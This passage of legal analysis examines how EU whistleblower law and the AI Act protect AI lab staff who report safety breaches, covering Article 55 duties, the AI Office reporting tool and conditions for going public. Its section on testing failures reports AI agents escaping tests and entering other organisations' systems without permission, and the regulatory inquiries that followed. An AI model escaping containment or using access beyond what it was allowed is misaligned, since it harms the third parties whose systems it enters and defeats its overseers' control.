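In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five states for being late to transpose the Directive. Germany was fined €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 and Luxembourg €375,000, according to the Court's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025). Estonia also faced €1,500 for each further day of delay. These judgments do not settle how national courts should apply the burden of proof or the trade-secret rule.

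The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) found errors in most of the national provisions that an AI employee would need. It seldom names the states responsible, so an employee usually cannot use it to check their own country's law.

| Provision | Errors the Commission found |
|---|---|
| Motive (Article 6) | A few states appear to take it into account |
| Liability for disclosure (Article 21(2)) | Several states add conditions, such as good faith |
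| Lawsuits (Article 21(7)) | Most states narrow the immunity, for example by excluding facilitators or public disclosures |
| Trade secrets (Article 21(7)) | Several states implemented the rule incorrectly |
| Burden of proof (Article 21(5)) | Several states require more of the employee, such as initial evidence that the report caused the measure; one limits the presumption to two years |
| Interim relief (Article 21(6)) | Some laws do not provide it |

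Another finding is that several states had failed to include laws that the EU added to the directive's list after 2019, and the AI Act is one of these later additions. Koivula and Koch expected some countries to lag. If a national statute has a fixed list that omits the AI Act, a court may be unable to fill the gap through interpretation, so the engineer would do well to identify a product-safety or data-protection breach as well. However, the European Commission found that a large majority of states protect reports on more subjects than the directive requires. A few cover every breach of EU law, which would automatically include breaches of the AI Act.

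In April 2026, NEIWA (2026), a network of European authorities that handle whistleblower reports, told the Commission that courts apply the reversed burden of proof unevenly and that whistleblowers lack effective interim protection, such as immediate suspension of a dismissal. Many authorities cannot fine an employer that retaliates. NEIWA also warned that exclusion from opportunities and career stagnation are especially hard to prove. At an AI lab, such exclusion might mean losing access to the most advanced model or to the computing power needed for an experiment.

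*New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (Government Accountability Project, 2026) announced a study of all 27 national laws, which the campaign group carried out with Whistleblowing International Network. The laws scored an average of 14.2 out of 20 against best-practice standards, according to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026). The directive itself has scored 16.5 out of 20 against international best practice, so the national average is less bad than it sounds. National laws scored 88.9% on banning gag orders, so Article 24 is among the better-implemented provisions. But half of them fell short on full compensation, and 44.4% fell short on interim relief.

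The lowest score, 14.8%, was for protecting people who report problems as part of their normal duties. Many of the people most likely to find a dangerous capability at an AI lab test for it as part of their job. A tester who sends an alarming result to a manager may think they have reported a breach, but the lab may later describe the message as routine work. The tester would be safer sending a separate report through the official channel, stating which law they believe the lab is breaking.

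Nowers also summarises a Transparency International study which found that courts rarely reinstate whistleblowers and that compensation is often slow or capped. Penalties range from €15 to €1 million, and even the highest would be a minor expense for a large AI lab. Another project, VoiceGuard, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals in six countries. In the cases it examined, employers tended to discredit whistleblowers before investigating their reports. Whistleblowers in Luxembourg were much more positive than the others, but this may reflect only a handful of cases.

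Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have amended their laws, in several cases under pressure from the EU, either after criticism from the Commission or to meet conditions for EU funding. But as of April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of national laws, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

The directive required the Commission to publish a full evaluation by 17 December 2025, but *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that the Commission was still collecting answers to a public questionnaire until 22 April 2026. Nowers expected the evaluation by the end of that year. It could lead to amendments, and NEIWA wants any amendments to extend protection to reports of serious wrongdoing beyond the listed EU laws, because people often cannot tell whether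 their concern is on the list. Campaigners are wary of reopening the text because the EU is trying to reduce administrative burdens on companies and might weaken the directive in the process.

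## Which AI safety concerns count as breaches of EU law

Of the laws the Whistleblower Directive covers, the AI Act matters most to AI lab staff. The Act mostly regulates how a lab deals with a danger and does not forbid dangerous capabilities as such. If employees at two different labs revealed the same alarming test result, the directive might therefore protect only the one whose lab had mishandled it.

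### Article 87

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the people who report them. This covers infringements of any part of the Act, so an employee can report a banned practice or a missing warning label as well as a badly tested model.

Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day the AI Office gained the power to enforce duties that had bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Before Article 87 took effect, the European Commission warned potential whistleblowers that they had "no legal protection against retaliation" if they broke a confidentiality agreement to report a breach of the Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. An employee can now report a breach from before August 2026, because Article 87 applies regardless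 of when the breach happened. Someone who reported in July 2026 and lost their job in September is in a weaker position, because the directive did not yet cover the report.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation. The amendments left Article 87, the four duties in Article 55 and the research exemptions unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some other duties do not apply yet. For instance, certain users of high-risk AI systems need not assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, so failing to do so is not yet a breach (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

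No member state can repeal Article 87, because the AI Act is a regulation. But the AI Act did not amend the annex of the Whistleblower Directive, which lists the other laws the directive covers, and some national statutes have their own lists. An engineer whose national statute omits the AI Act can argue that Article 87 applies directly. The lab would reply that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that a directive cannot impose duties on a private company. The engineer's reading fits the purpose of Article 87 better, but a court might not accept it.

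### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model is capable enough to qualify, so hiding such a model from the Commission is itself a breach.

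Here are the four duties, with a concern that would probably be a breach of each and one that probably would not.

| Duty | Probably a breach | Probably not a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave | The lab releases a highly capable model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon | The lab uses a well-regarded test, although one of its researchers prefers another |
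| Assess and reduce systemic risks | The lab finds a dangerous capability and releases the model with no safeguards against it | The lab finds the same capability, restricts access and adds safeguards that work |
| Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay | The lab learns that its model contributed to a death and tells nobody | A model behaves dangerously in an isolated test and harms nobody |
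| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity | Any employee can copy the weights of the lab's best model without leaving a trace | A thief steals a list of conference guests from an unrelated computer |

The isolated test is not a breach because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. Those consequences are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss may still be evidence that the lab has breached another duty, such as the duty to reduce risks.

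Article 53 also requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the results of its evaluations, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk. A lab that removes a failed test from this documentation breaches Article 53, even if it has dealt with the danger the test revealed. It is not a breach to leave the result out of a public blog post.

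### The Code of Practice

Words such as "adequate" are open to dispute. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into more detailed commitments. Most leading Western labs signed it, but Meta did not (Euronews, 2026).

A lab that signs the Code must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. It should release the model only if all systemic risks are at acceptable levels, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Under the Code, labs should also remind their staff periodically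 of the company's whistleblower policy.

Breaking the Code is not automatically a breach of the AI Act. Under Article 55(2), a lab may rely on the Code to show that it has met its duties; otherwise it must show this in some other adequate way. A lab that misses one of the Code's deadlines by a day might still have reported "without undue delay". But an employee has good grounds to suspect a breach if the lab has told the AI Office that it complies by following the Code and the employee finds that it does not. A Meta employee would have to argue from Article 55 itself, although the Code is still useful evidence of what experts consider adequate.

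In the Paris example, the release probably breached the duty to reduce risk, if the model is in the systemic-risk category. The lab could reply that it had set the threshold very cautiously and that its ordinary filters were enough. This defence would be harder to make if the lab had signed the Code, because it should then have decided before the release that the risk was acceptable and told the AI Office why. The engineer can be protected without proving that the release was a breach.

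### Dangers that the lab has handled properly

If a lab restricts access to a model, adds effective safeguards and reports everything it should to the AI Office, an engineer who believes the model is still too dangerous to exist has no breach to report.

The AI Office might want to hear from this engineer anyway. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk", whether or not the lab has broken a rule. The AI Office can then evaluate the model, and if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the lab to reduce the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that the AI Office's online reporting tool accepts reports of "harmful practices or other violations". AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, quotes a broader description, which includes activities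 that could endanger health or public trust. Article 87, however, protects only people who report infringements, so employees who report other concerns do so at their own risk, even though the AI Office can invite and use their information.

The employee may be able to avoid this problem by looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. If the lab's filter misses a third of the dangerous requests in internal tests, it may be inadequate, and the test results are information about a possible breach. A general feeling that the lab is too optimistic would not be enough. If the safeguards show no such weakness, the employee has to rely instead on the free-expression exception in the Trade Secrets Directive, on the weakest of the three grades of public interest in *Halet*, or on a wider national law.

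### Broken promises

Many labs publish safety policies in which they promise, for example, to pause a release if a model passes a certain threshold. Breaking such a promise is not in itself a breach of EU law, but it can become one in several ways.

The lab may have given the AI Office the same policy as evidence of how it complies with the AI Act. If it then ignores the policy, it must show that it reduced the risk in some other way. If a lab offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that commitment binding by formal decision under Article 93(3).

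Consumer law may help too. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies from misleading consumers about the extent of their commitments if this is likely to affect what consumers buy, and the Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of this law. A lab that advertises "independent testing before every release" to subscribers and then skips the testing could well be in breach. The argument is strongest for a specific promise in the lab's marketing and would be weak for a vague statement of values or an internal policy that no customer has seen.

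A broken promise that the lab made only to its staff is the least likely concern to count as a breach of EU law. If managers promised the safety team a fifth of the company's computing power and then gave it much less, the team would need evidence that the shortage led to inadequate testing or safeguards.

### Models used only inside the company

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, that is, supply them to others in the course of business. A lab could therefore argue that the duties in Article 55 do not apply to a model that only its own staff use.

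The Act also applies to AI systems that a company "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a general-purpose model therefore comes under the Act once a company builds it into a system for internal use. Article 55 supports this to some extent, since it covers risks from the "development" and "use" of a model as well as from its release. Recital 97 also supports it, because it would exempt some models that companies use for purely internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

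The lab would answer that a recital cannot extend the scope of an article, and that "putting into service" is defined only for AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models. This argument is reasonable, and Koivula and Koch considered it unclear whether the Whistleblower Directive would cover risks that arise only from internal use. The wider reading is probably right where staff in Paris use the system every day, because that is plainly use in the Union. Applying the Act to a model that only staff in San Francisco use would be much harder.

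A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Labs increasingly use their best models for AI research, so they may want to rely on this exemption. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* considers it narrow. A model that also writes code for the lab's commercial products, or answers questions for its sales team, does not have research as its sole purpose.

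### Failures during testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Two incidents in summer 2026 raised the question of how far this exemption goes. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models. A model that Anthropic was testing entered the systems of three other organisations without permission.

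On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered some documents about the summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests. Uuk's newsletter reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

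On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not found that either company broke the law.

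Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interview, also reports his view that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. The definition of putting into service supports this, since it requires the company to supply a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to break into other companies' computers. Fairness is another argument for this reading, because the AI Act carries heavy fines and a company should be able to tell from its text what it must do.

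A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a reason to regulate such tests, but it does not show that the Act does so. Article 2(8) exempts activities based on when they take place, regardless of the outcome. Its exception for "testing in real world conditions" gives the Commission's position little support, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory.

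The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development. Much of that work has to happen before release, so the duty would have much less effect if nothing done before release could breach it. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is stronger if the lab later released the model in the EU, and strongest for further tests on a model already on the market, because Article 2(8) does not exempt those tests. For a model that the lab tested and then abandoned, Scannell's reading seems right.

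Even if the AI Act applied, the companies may not have broken it, because a lab could have taken every reasonable precaution and still have had an escape. A lab must report an intrusion as a serious incident only if the intrusion caused one of the harms in the Act's definition, such as serious damage to property.

The uncertainty matters less for an employee than for the Commission. To fine a lab, the Commission has to show that the Act applied and that the lab broke it. The employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe both. As long as the Commission maintains that it can act when an escaped model affects the EU market, an employee who reports such an escape very likely has reasonable grounds to believe the same. A court ruling against the Commission's interpretation could change this, but only for reports made after it.

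Such reports could also be valuable. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the scientific panel told the Commission that many incidents may be going unreported.

### Future breaches and evasion

The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen, which makes the exemption for testing less important. Suppose the Paris engineer had found the score two weeks before the release, and an email showed that managers had decided to add no safeguards. Testing the model would still be exempt, but the engineer could already report the planned release as a likely breach. The release date and the written decision would be good evidence that the breach was likely. A worry that managers might give in to commercial pressure next year would probably be too speculative.

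The directive's definition of a breach also includes acts that defeat the object or purpose of a law. Recital 42 describes these as abusive practices that do not formally appear unlawful. For example, a lab might call a model "experimental" for a year while hundreds of its staff and a few customers use it for ordinary work. If the label served only to keep the model within the testing exemption, an employee could report the arrangement even if each step looked lawful.

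This part of the definition has limits. Almost any danger could be said to defeat the AI Act's broad aim of protecting health and safety, so a court would probably look for evidence that the lab was evading a particular rule. An employee who reports suspected evasion should therefore identify the rule and explain how the lab is evading it.

### Other EU laws

The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in many other fields, and some of these laws have no exemption for testing. Article 2(8) of the AI Act requires testing to comply with other applicable EU law.

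Data protection is the most useful of these fields. An employee can report a suspected breach of the General Data Protection Regulation if a lab tests a model on real customers' conversations without a lawful basis, or if poor security lets an escaped agent copy personal data. Rules on the security of networks and information systems may also apply to a lab that provides cloud services. Product-safety law is more relevant to a model inside a toy or a car than to a chatbot.

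None of these laws fits well with the engineer's main concern, that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The directive's list includes "public health", but that heading covers subjects such as medicines, donated organs, patients' rights and tobacco, not every threat to people's health. The other laws therefore help an employee only where the facts support using them. An employee who reported a data-protection problem would be protected for disclosing that problem, but not for disclosing an unrelated biological test score.

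### National laws that cover dangers

France, Ireland and Sweden all protect warnings that the Whistleblower Directive does not cover, but in different ways.

| Country | What the law covers beyond breaches of EU law | Main difficulty for AI lab staff |
|---|---|---|
| France | Any crime or breach of national law, and any "threat or harm to the public interest" | The person must act in good faith and without direct payment |
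| Ireland | Breaches of most legal obligations, and likely danger to any individual's health or safety | Dangers that it is the worker's or employer's job to detect, unless the employer has done something wrong |
| Sweden | Irregularities whose disclosure is in the public interest | Something must be irregular, though not necessarily illegal |

French law helps the Paris engineer most. Sapin II, a 2016 statute, originally required a threat to the public interest to be serious, but parliament removed this condition in 2022. The threat does not have to result from unlawful conduct or anyone's fault. A model that could help someone start an epidemic is a plausible example, although the lab would argue that its safeguards had removed the threat. An engineer who meets the statute's conditions is protected from dismissal, and does not owe damages if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary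 to protect the interests at stake.

The payment condition allows the engineer to keep their salary, but they should not sell the story to a newspaper. The EU directive does not require good faith, so for a breach of the AI Act the engineer should rely on the part of French law that implements the directive and argue that protection under it cannot depend on motive.

Irish law can protect workers who report a danger abroad, even if another country's law applies to it, so an engineer in Dublin could report a dangerous test at the company's laboratory in California. The exclusion that makes Irish law risky for safety testers might not affect a software engineer who came across the same result by chance, provided that finding such dangers was not part of the employer's function either.

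Sweden's 2021 statute replaced one that covered only serious irregularities. The new law clearly covers some lawful conduct, such as a reckless but legal decision to shorten a test. Whether it covers a dangerous capability that a lab is managing well is less clear. An employee who reported such a capability would have to persuade a court that the situation itself was irregular. It would be easier to show a "threat", the term used in French law.

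These wider laws can also defeat a trade-secret claim, but their protection depends more on the country than that of Article 87. An engineer who moves from a lab's Paris office to one in a country that protects only reports of listed breaches may lose the right to warn about a danger that breaks no law.

### National security

The Whistleblower Directive leaves member states responsible for national security and excludes reports about certain defence contracts. Koivula and Koch note that EU courts have strictly interpreted the treaty provision behind this exclusion.

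The AI Act itself excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. If a lab builds a targeting system for a defence ministry, an employee who considers it unsafe normally has no breach of the AI Act to report.

The exclusion for military use covers only AI systems used exclusively for that purpose, and it does not mention general-purpose models. A lab that also sells the underlying model to the public must therefore still meet its Article 55 duties for that model. An employee who discovers that the public model's weights are badly protected can report this, even if an army is one of the customers.

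Information about biological weapons or cyberattacks does not fall outside EU law simply because it is dangerous. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a member state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, and a company has an even weaker claim to do so. If a government has formally classified the test results, however, disclosing them could be a crime, so the employee needs advice on that country's secrecy laws before sending them to anyone. French and Swedish whistleblower law both exclude such material.

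Article 10 of the Convention can still apply where the directive does not. In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the Strasbourg court ruled in favour of a member of the Romanian intelligence service who had been given a suspended prison sentence for publicly revealing unlawful telephone surveillance. An AI employee who revealed a classified test of a lawful system would have a much weaker case, because the Romanian disclosure exposed serious misconduct by the authorities.

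## Reporting inside the company, to regulators and to the public

Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells about a suspected breach of EU law. Under the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, the Paris engineer can report the test score to the lab, an authority or both, in any order. The directive protects publication only under stricter conditions, and the engineer may have to judge quickly and alone whether the case meets them.

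### Reporting to the employer

Every private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. The threshold applies to each legal entity, so a French subsidiary with 30 employees may not need one even if its American parent employs thousands. A government can require channels at smaller companies after assessing the risks of their work, which would be sensible for small AI labs.

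The company must keep the reporter's identity confidential and put an impartial person or department in charge of following up. It must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. In that feedback, the company only has to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. A lab could arguably meet the deadline by explaining at the end of the three months that it has begun a review, even if the model concerned has already been on sale for ten weeks.

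The directive defines an internal report as one made within a legal entity. If the Paris office has only a global hotline run from California, the engineer should ask, preferably in writing, whether that is also the French company's official channel, and keep the written answer. It could well be, because a company may hire an outside provider to run its channel.

An internal report is often the quickest way to fix a mistake, because a safety team can postpone a release in an afternoon. It also keeps the score inside the company. Reporting internally is the obvious first step if the engineer thinks the deployment team overlooked the score. But if an email shows that senior managers saw it and went ahead anyway, an internal report mainly warns them that somebody has noticed.

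### Going straight to an authority

The European Commission's original 2018 proposal would generally have required employees to report internally first. A paper from the Council of the EU (2019) describes the compromise that replaced this rule, under which member states only have to encourage internal reporting. Article 7(2) of the directive limits this encouragement to cases where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. Article 10 lets employees report "directly" to an authority without giving a reason.

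The engineer should still write down a reason, because a court applying Article 10 of the Convention may ask for one. Recital 62 of the directive lists several that could fit an AI lab: the person ultimately responsible is involved in the breach, someone might hide or destroy evidence, or the breach requires urgent action to protect people's health and safety.

Each member state designates its own authorities to receive reports. According to Koivula and Koch, these include the Défenseur des droits in France, the Federal Office of Justice in Germany and the Protected Disclosures Commissioner in Ireland. Writing before August 2026, they noted that Ireland had not yet named a specialised recipient for reports about AI. An authority that cannot deal with a report must pass it securely to one that can, and tell the reporter. A report about a general-purpose model should therefore reach the AI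 Office, though forwarding takes time.

National authorities may close a case if the breach is clearly minor, or if a repeated report adds nothing new. Closing a case does not remove the engineer's protection for making the report.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its own online whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes it as the first in the world specifically for AI. One lab insider whom AIWI had surveyed wanted a channel where sharing information was clearly "both authorized and appropriate".

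The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission's guidance, as quoted by Creatives Unite, mentions current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can also stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. This is a big advantage over an unsigned letter, because a test score, for example, may make little sense without an explanation.

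The deadlines below for the AI Office come from Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

| | Internal channel | National authority | AI Office tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 7 days | 7 days | 7 working days |
| Decision on whether it can handle the case | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline | 14 working days |
| Feedback | 3 months | 3 months, or 6 if justified | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |
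| Anonymous reports | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Accepted |
| Basis for these rules | Directive and national law | Directive and national law | AI Office's own commitments |

AIWI reports that three designated staff members receive all reports, and that the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. It considers these safeguards stronger than those of the Commission's channels for its digital platform laws. AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so its assessment is not independent, and it says it cannot verify how the safeguards work in practice. The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many reports the tool has received or what happened to them.

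This tool is separate from the AI Office's complaints tool, which is open to anyone. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, complainants must identify themselves and cannot use that form for infringements of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. Those are the articles that matter most to staff who work on general-purpose models.

Under Article 6(3), people who report anonymously have full protection if they are later identified and suffer retaliation. But they must then prove that they made the report, so it would help the engineer to keep the login for the secure inbox and a copy of what they sent, preferably not on the lab's laptop.

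### Whether the AI Office counts as an authority

The directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, so a report to the AI Office is not strictly an external report. Under Article 6(4), however, people who report a breach to a relevant EU institution, body, office or agency qualify for protection "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". An engineer who reports to the AI Office therefore has the same protection against dismissal, and the same defence to a trade-secret claim, as one who reports to the Défenseur des droits.

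A lab would have a weak objection if it argued that no provision of the AI Act establishes the tool. It might cite Recital 35, which refers to people who report to EU bodies "pursuant to Union legislation", but Article 6(4) contains no such condition, and the AI Office enforces the duties in question.

The directive requires member states to hold their national authorities to rules on deadlines, confidentiality and follow-up, but these rules do not bind the Commission, which the AI Office is part of. The AI Office has voluntarily adopted similar standards, which an engineer would find harder to enforce than a statute. Remedies for retaliation come from national law, so an engineer who loses their job has to ask a French court to reinstate them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* incorrectly describes the AI Office as gaining powers in August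 2026 to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

It is also uncertain whether the engineer would be entitled to go public if the AI Office did not respond. Article 15 protects publication after an unsuccessful report made "in accordance with Chapters II and III", and those chapters deal with reports to companies and national authorities. The engineer could argue that Article 6(4) treats a report to the AI Office like a report to a national authority for all purposes. The lab would answer that Article 6(4) protects only the report itself. The engineer's reading is better, because the lab's would give employees a reason to avoid the one authority that can act on their report. But the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter evidently saw a gap. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked for an AI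 Office channel with the same rights as national channels, including "public disclosure options, and clarity around trade secret disclosures".

French law largely removes this doubt for the Paris engineer. It names competent EU bodies among the recipients of external reports, and allows publication if those bodies take no appropriate action within a set period. Elsewhere, the simplest precaution is to send the same report to a national authority on the same day. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but their paper predates the tool. Reporting to both has disadvantages, since more people learn about the report and some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports.

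### What authorities may do with a trade secret

Article 16(4) of the directive allows a national authority that receives a trade secret to use or disclose it only as far as proper follow-up requires. Follow-up includes checking the allegation, investigating and prosecuting. An authority could therefore forward the score to the AI Office, but could not pass it to a domestic AI company that competes with the American lab.

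Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including the Commission and its AI Office, to protect trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain in their work. They must also have adequate cybersecurity. One exception covers the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, and another allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee confidentiality. Neither exception allows the AI Office to publish a lab's files merely because they are of interest.

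These duties make a regulator the safest recipient. The lab loses little commercially when the AI Office learns the score, so it would struggle to show serious harm under Article 10 of the Convention or an urgent need for an injunction. A regulator can also demand further documents itself, so the engineer can send only the score and the threshold and explain where the test record is. The engineer's report remains lawful even if an official later leaks the score.

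An authority must also protect the engineer's identity, including any details from which the lab could deduce it. National law may require disclosure in an investigation or court case, but the authority must normally warn the engineer first and explain why in writing. It is harder to prevent the lab from guessing. If only four people had opened the results file, a letter from the AI Office quoting the exact score would greatly narrow the search. The engineer should explain this risk in the report and suggest that the AI Office request all the lab's biological test results without mentioning that particular score.

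Secrecy may also prevent the AI Office from telling the engineer what it found in the lab's documents. The engineer may then not know whether the office has dealt with the danger properly, which matters if they are thinking of going public.

### When the directive protects going public

Public disclosure means making the information available in the public domain, for example by posting it online or giving it to a newspaper. Besides the directive's ordinary conditions, the engineer must meet one of those in Article 15:

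- They first reported to an authority, with or without an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action within the three months (or six, in justified cases) allowed for feedback.
- They reasonably believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They reasonably believe that an external report would bring a risk of retaliation, or would have little prospect of success because of the particular circumstances, for instance because someone may destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

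An internal report alone does not satisfy the first condition. If the lab ignores the engineer for three months, the engineer must normally then report to an authority and wait again.

Recital 79 calls for an objective assessment of whether action was appropriate, so action can qualify even if it isn't what the engineer wanted. Even closing a case because the breach was clearly minor can be appropriate. Suppose the AI Office examines the lab's new filter and finds it adequate. The engineer may think the AI Office is wrong, but can hardly claim that it did nothing. The engineer would have a better argument if the AI Office had closed the case without asking for the test results.

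The condition about evidence could help an employee at a lab that automatically deletes test logs after 30 days, or where a manager has told staff to tidy up the files. General doubts about the AI Office are not enough, since the directive requires "particular circumstances". The drafting experts called in 2025 for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but a staff shortage affects every report the office receives, so it is not particular to one case.

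Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently and often treat such disclosure as a last resort. The engineer should therefore read the national statute, or preferably have a lawyer read it, before calling a journalist.

### When the release is three weeks away

Suppose the engineer finds the score before the release and reports the planned release as a likely breach. The model comes out in three weeks without extra safeguards, but the authority has three months to respond, so the engineer cannot rely on the first condition for publication before the release.

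However, three months is the maximum, and an authority can act much faster. The Commission can ask a lab to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, and a phone call from the AI Office might be enough to delay a release. Recital 62 treats urgency as a reason to go to an authority, which suggests the legislators expected authorities to handle urgent cases. A lab would make this argument against an engineer who had gone straight to the press.

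The engineer would have to rely on "imminent or manifest danger". The danger can be imminent even if the injury would come later, because nobody can take back dangerous instructions once they are in the wrong hands, and the directive gives a risk of irreversible damage as an example. The engineer could give this answer if the lab objected that even a capable terrorist would need months after the release to make a virus. The directive also requires only that the engineer reasonably believed that the breach *may* be such a danger.

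How the lab plans to release the model should matter a great deal. If it publishes the model weights, anyone can copy them, and the lab cannot correct every copy later. A lab that offers the model only through its own website can add a filter the next day or withdraw the model. Some irreversible harm could still occur in the meantime, but a court might reasonably ask why the engineer did not give the AI Office a chance to intervene.

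| Situation | Condition to rely on | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab will publish the weights in three weeks, and an urgent report has brought only an acknowledgement | Risk of irreversible damage | Good |
| Lab will offer the model through its own website in three weeks, and the engineer has told no authority | Imminent danger | Doubtful |
| Model is already out, and users are getting usable instructions for a pathogen | Manifest danger | Good |
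| Release is six months away and managers are still discussing safeguards | None yet | Poor |
| AI Office has reviewed the safeguards and found them adequate | No appropriate action | Poor, unless it ignored important evidence |

If the release is three weeks away, the engineer should usually report to the AI Office and a national authority on the first day, give the release date in the first line and ask for an answer within a week. The directive does not require reporting to an authority first when the danger is imminent, but if nobody replies, the engineer's belief that publication was the only way to prevent the harm will look much more reasonable. If the engineer then publishes, they should leave out anything that is not needed to show the breach, especially details that would help someone misuse the model.

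An engineer who wrongly concludes that Article 15 protects a disclosure can still rely on Article 10 of the Convention, which is less strict about going directly to the press. The Strasbourg court prefers internal reports, but that is only one of its six criteria, and Halet won his case despite it.

### What the labs offer

Labs that signed the Code of Practice have promised to promote a "healthy risk culture". Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter lists signs of such a culture, including that the company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for example on its website. The list also includes not retaliating against anyone who gives a competent authority information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information.

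The second sign is broader in one respect than the Whistleblower Directive, because it covers risks even when there has been no breach. It would cover an engineer who told an authority about a dangerous capability that the lab had handled lawfully. But the Code presents these signs only as examples, joined by "and/or", so a lab can argue that it has not promised any particular one. An engineer could not sue on the Code directly, but could use it as evidence that a dismissal fell below the standard the lab had accepted.

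Companies' whistleblowing policies were hard to judge in 2025 because most had not been published in full. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found in July that OpenAI had published its full policy, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments. By December, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, was citing Google's greater openness about its policy as an example of progress, according to Fortune (2025).

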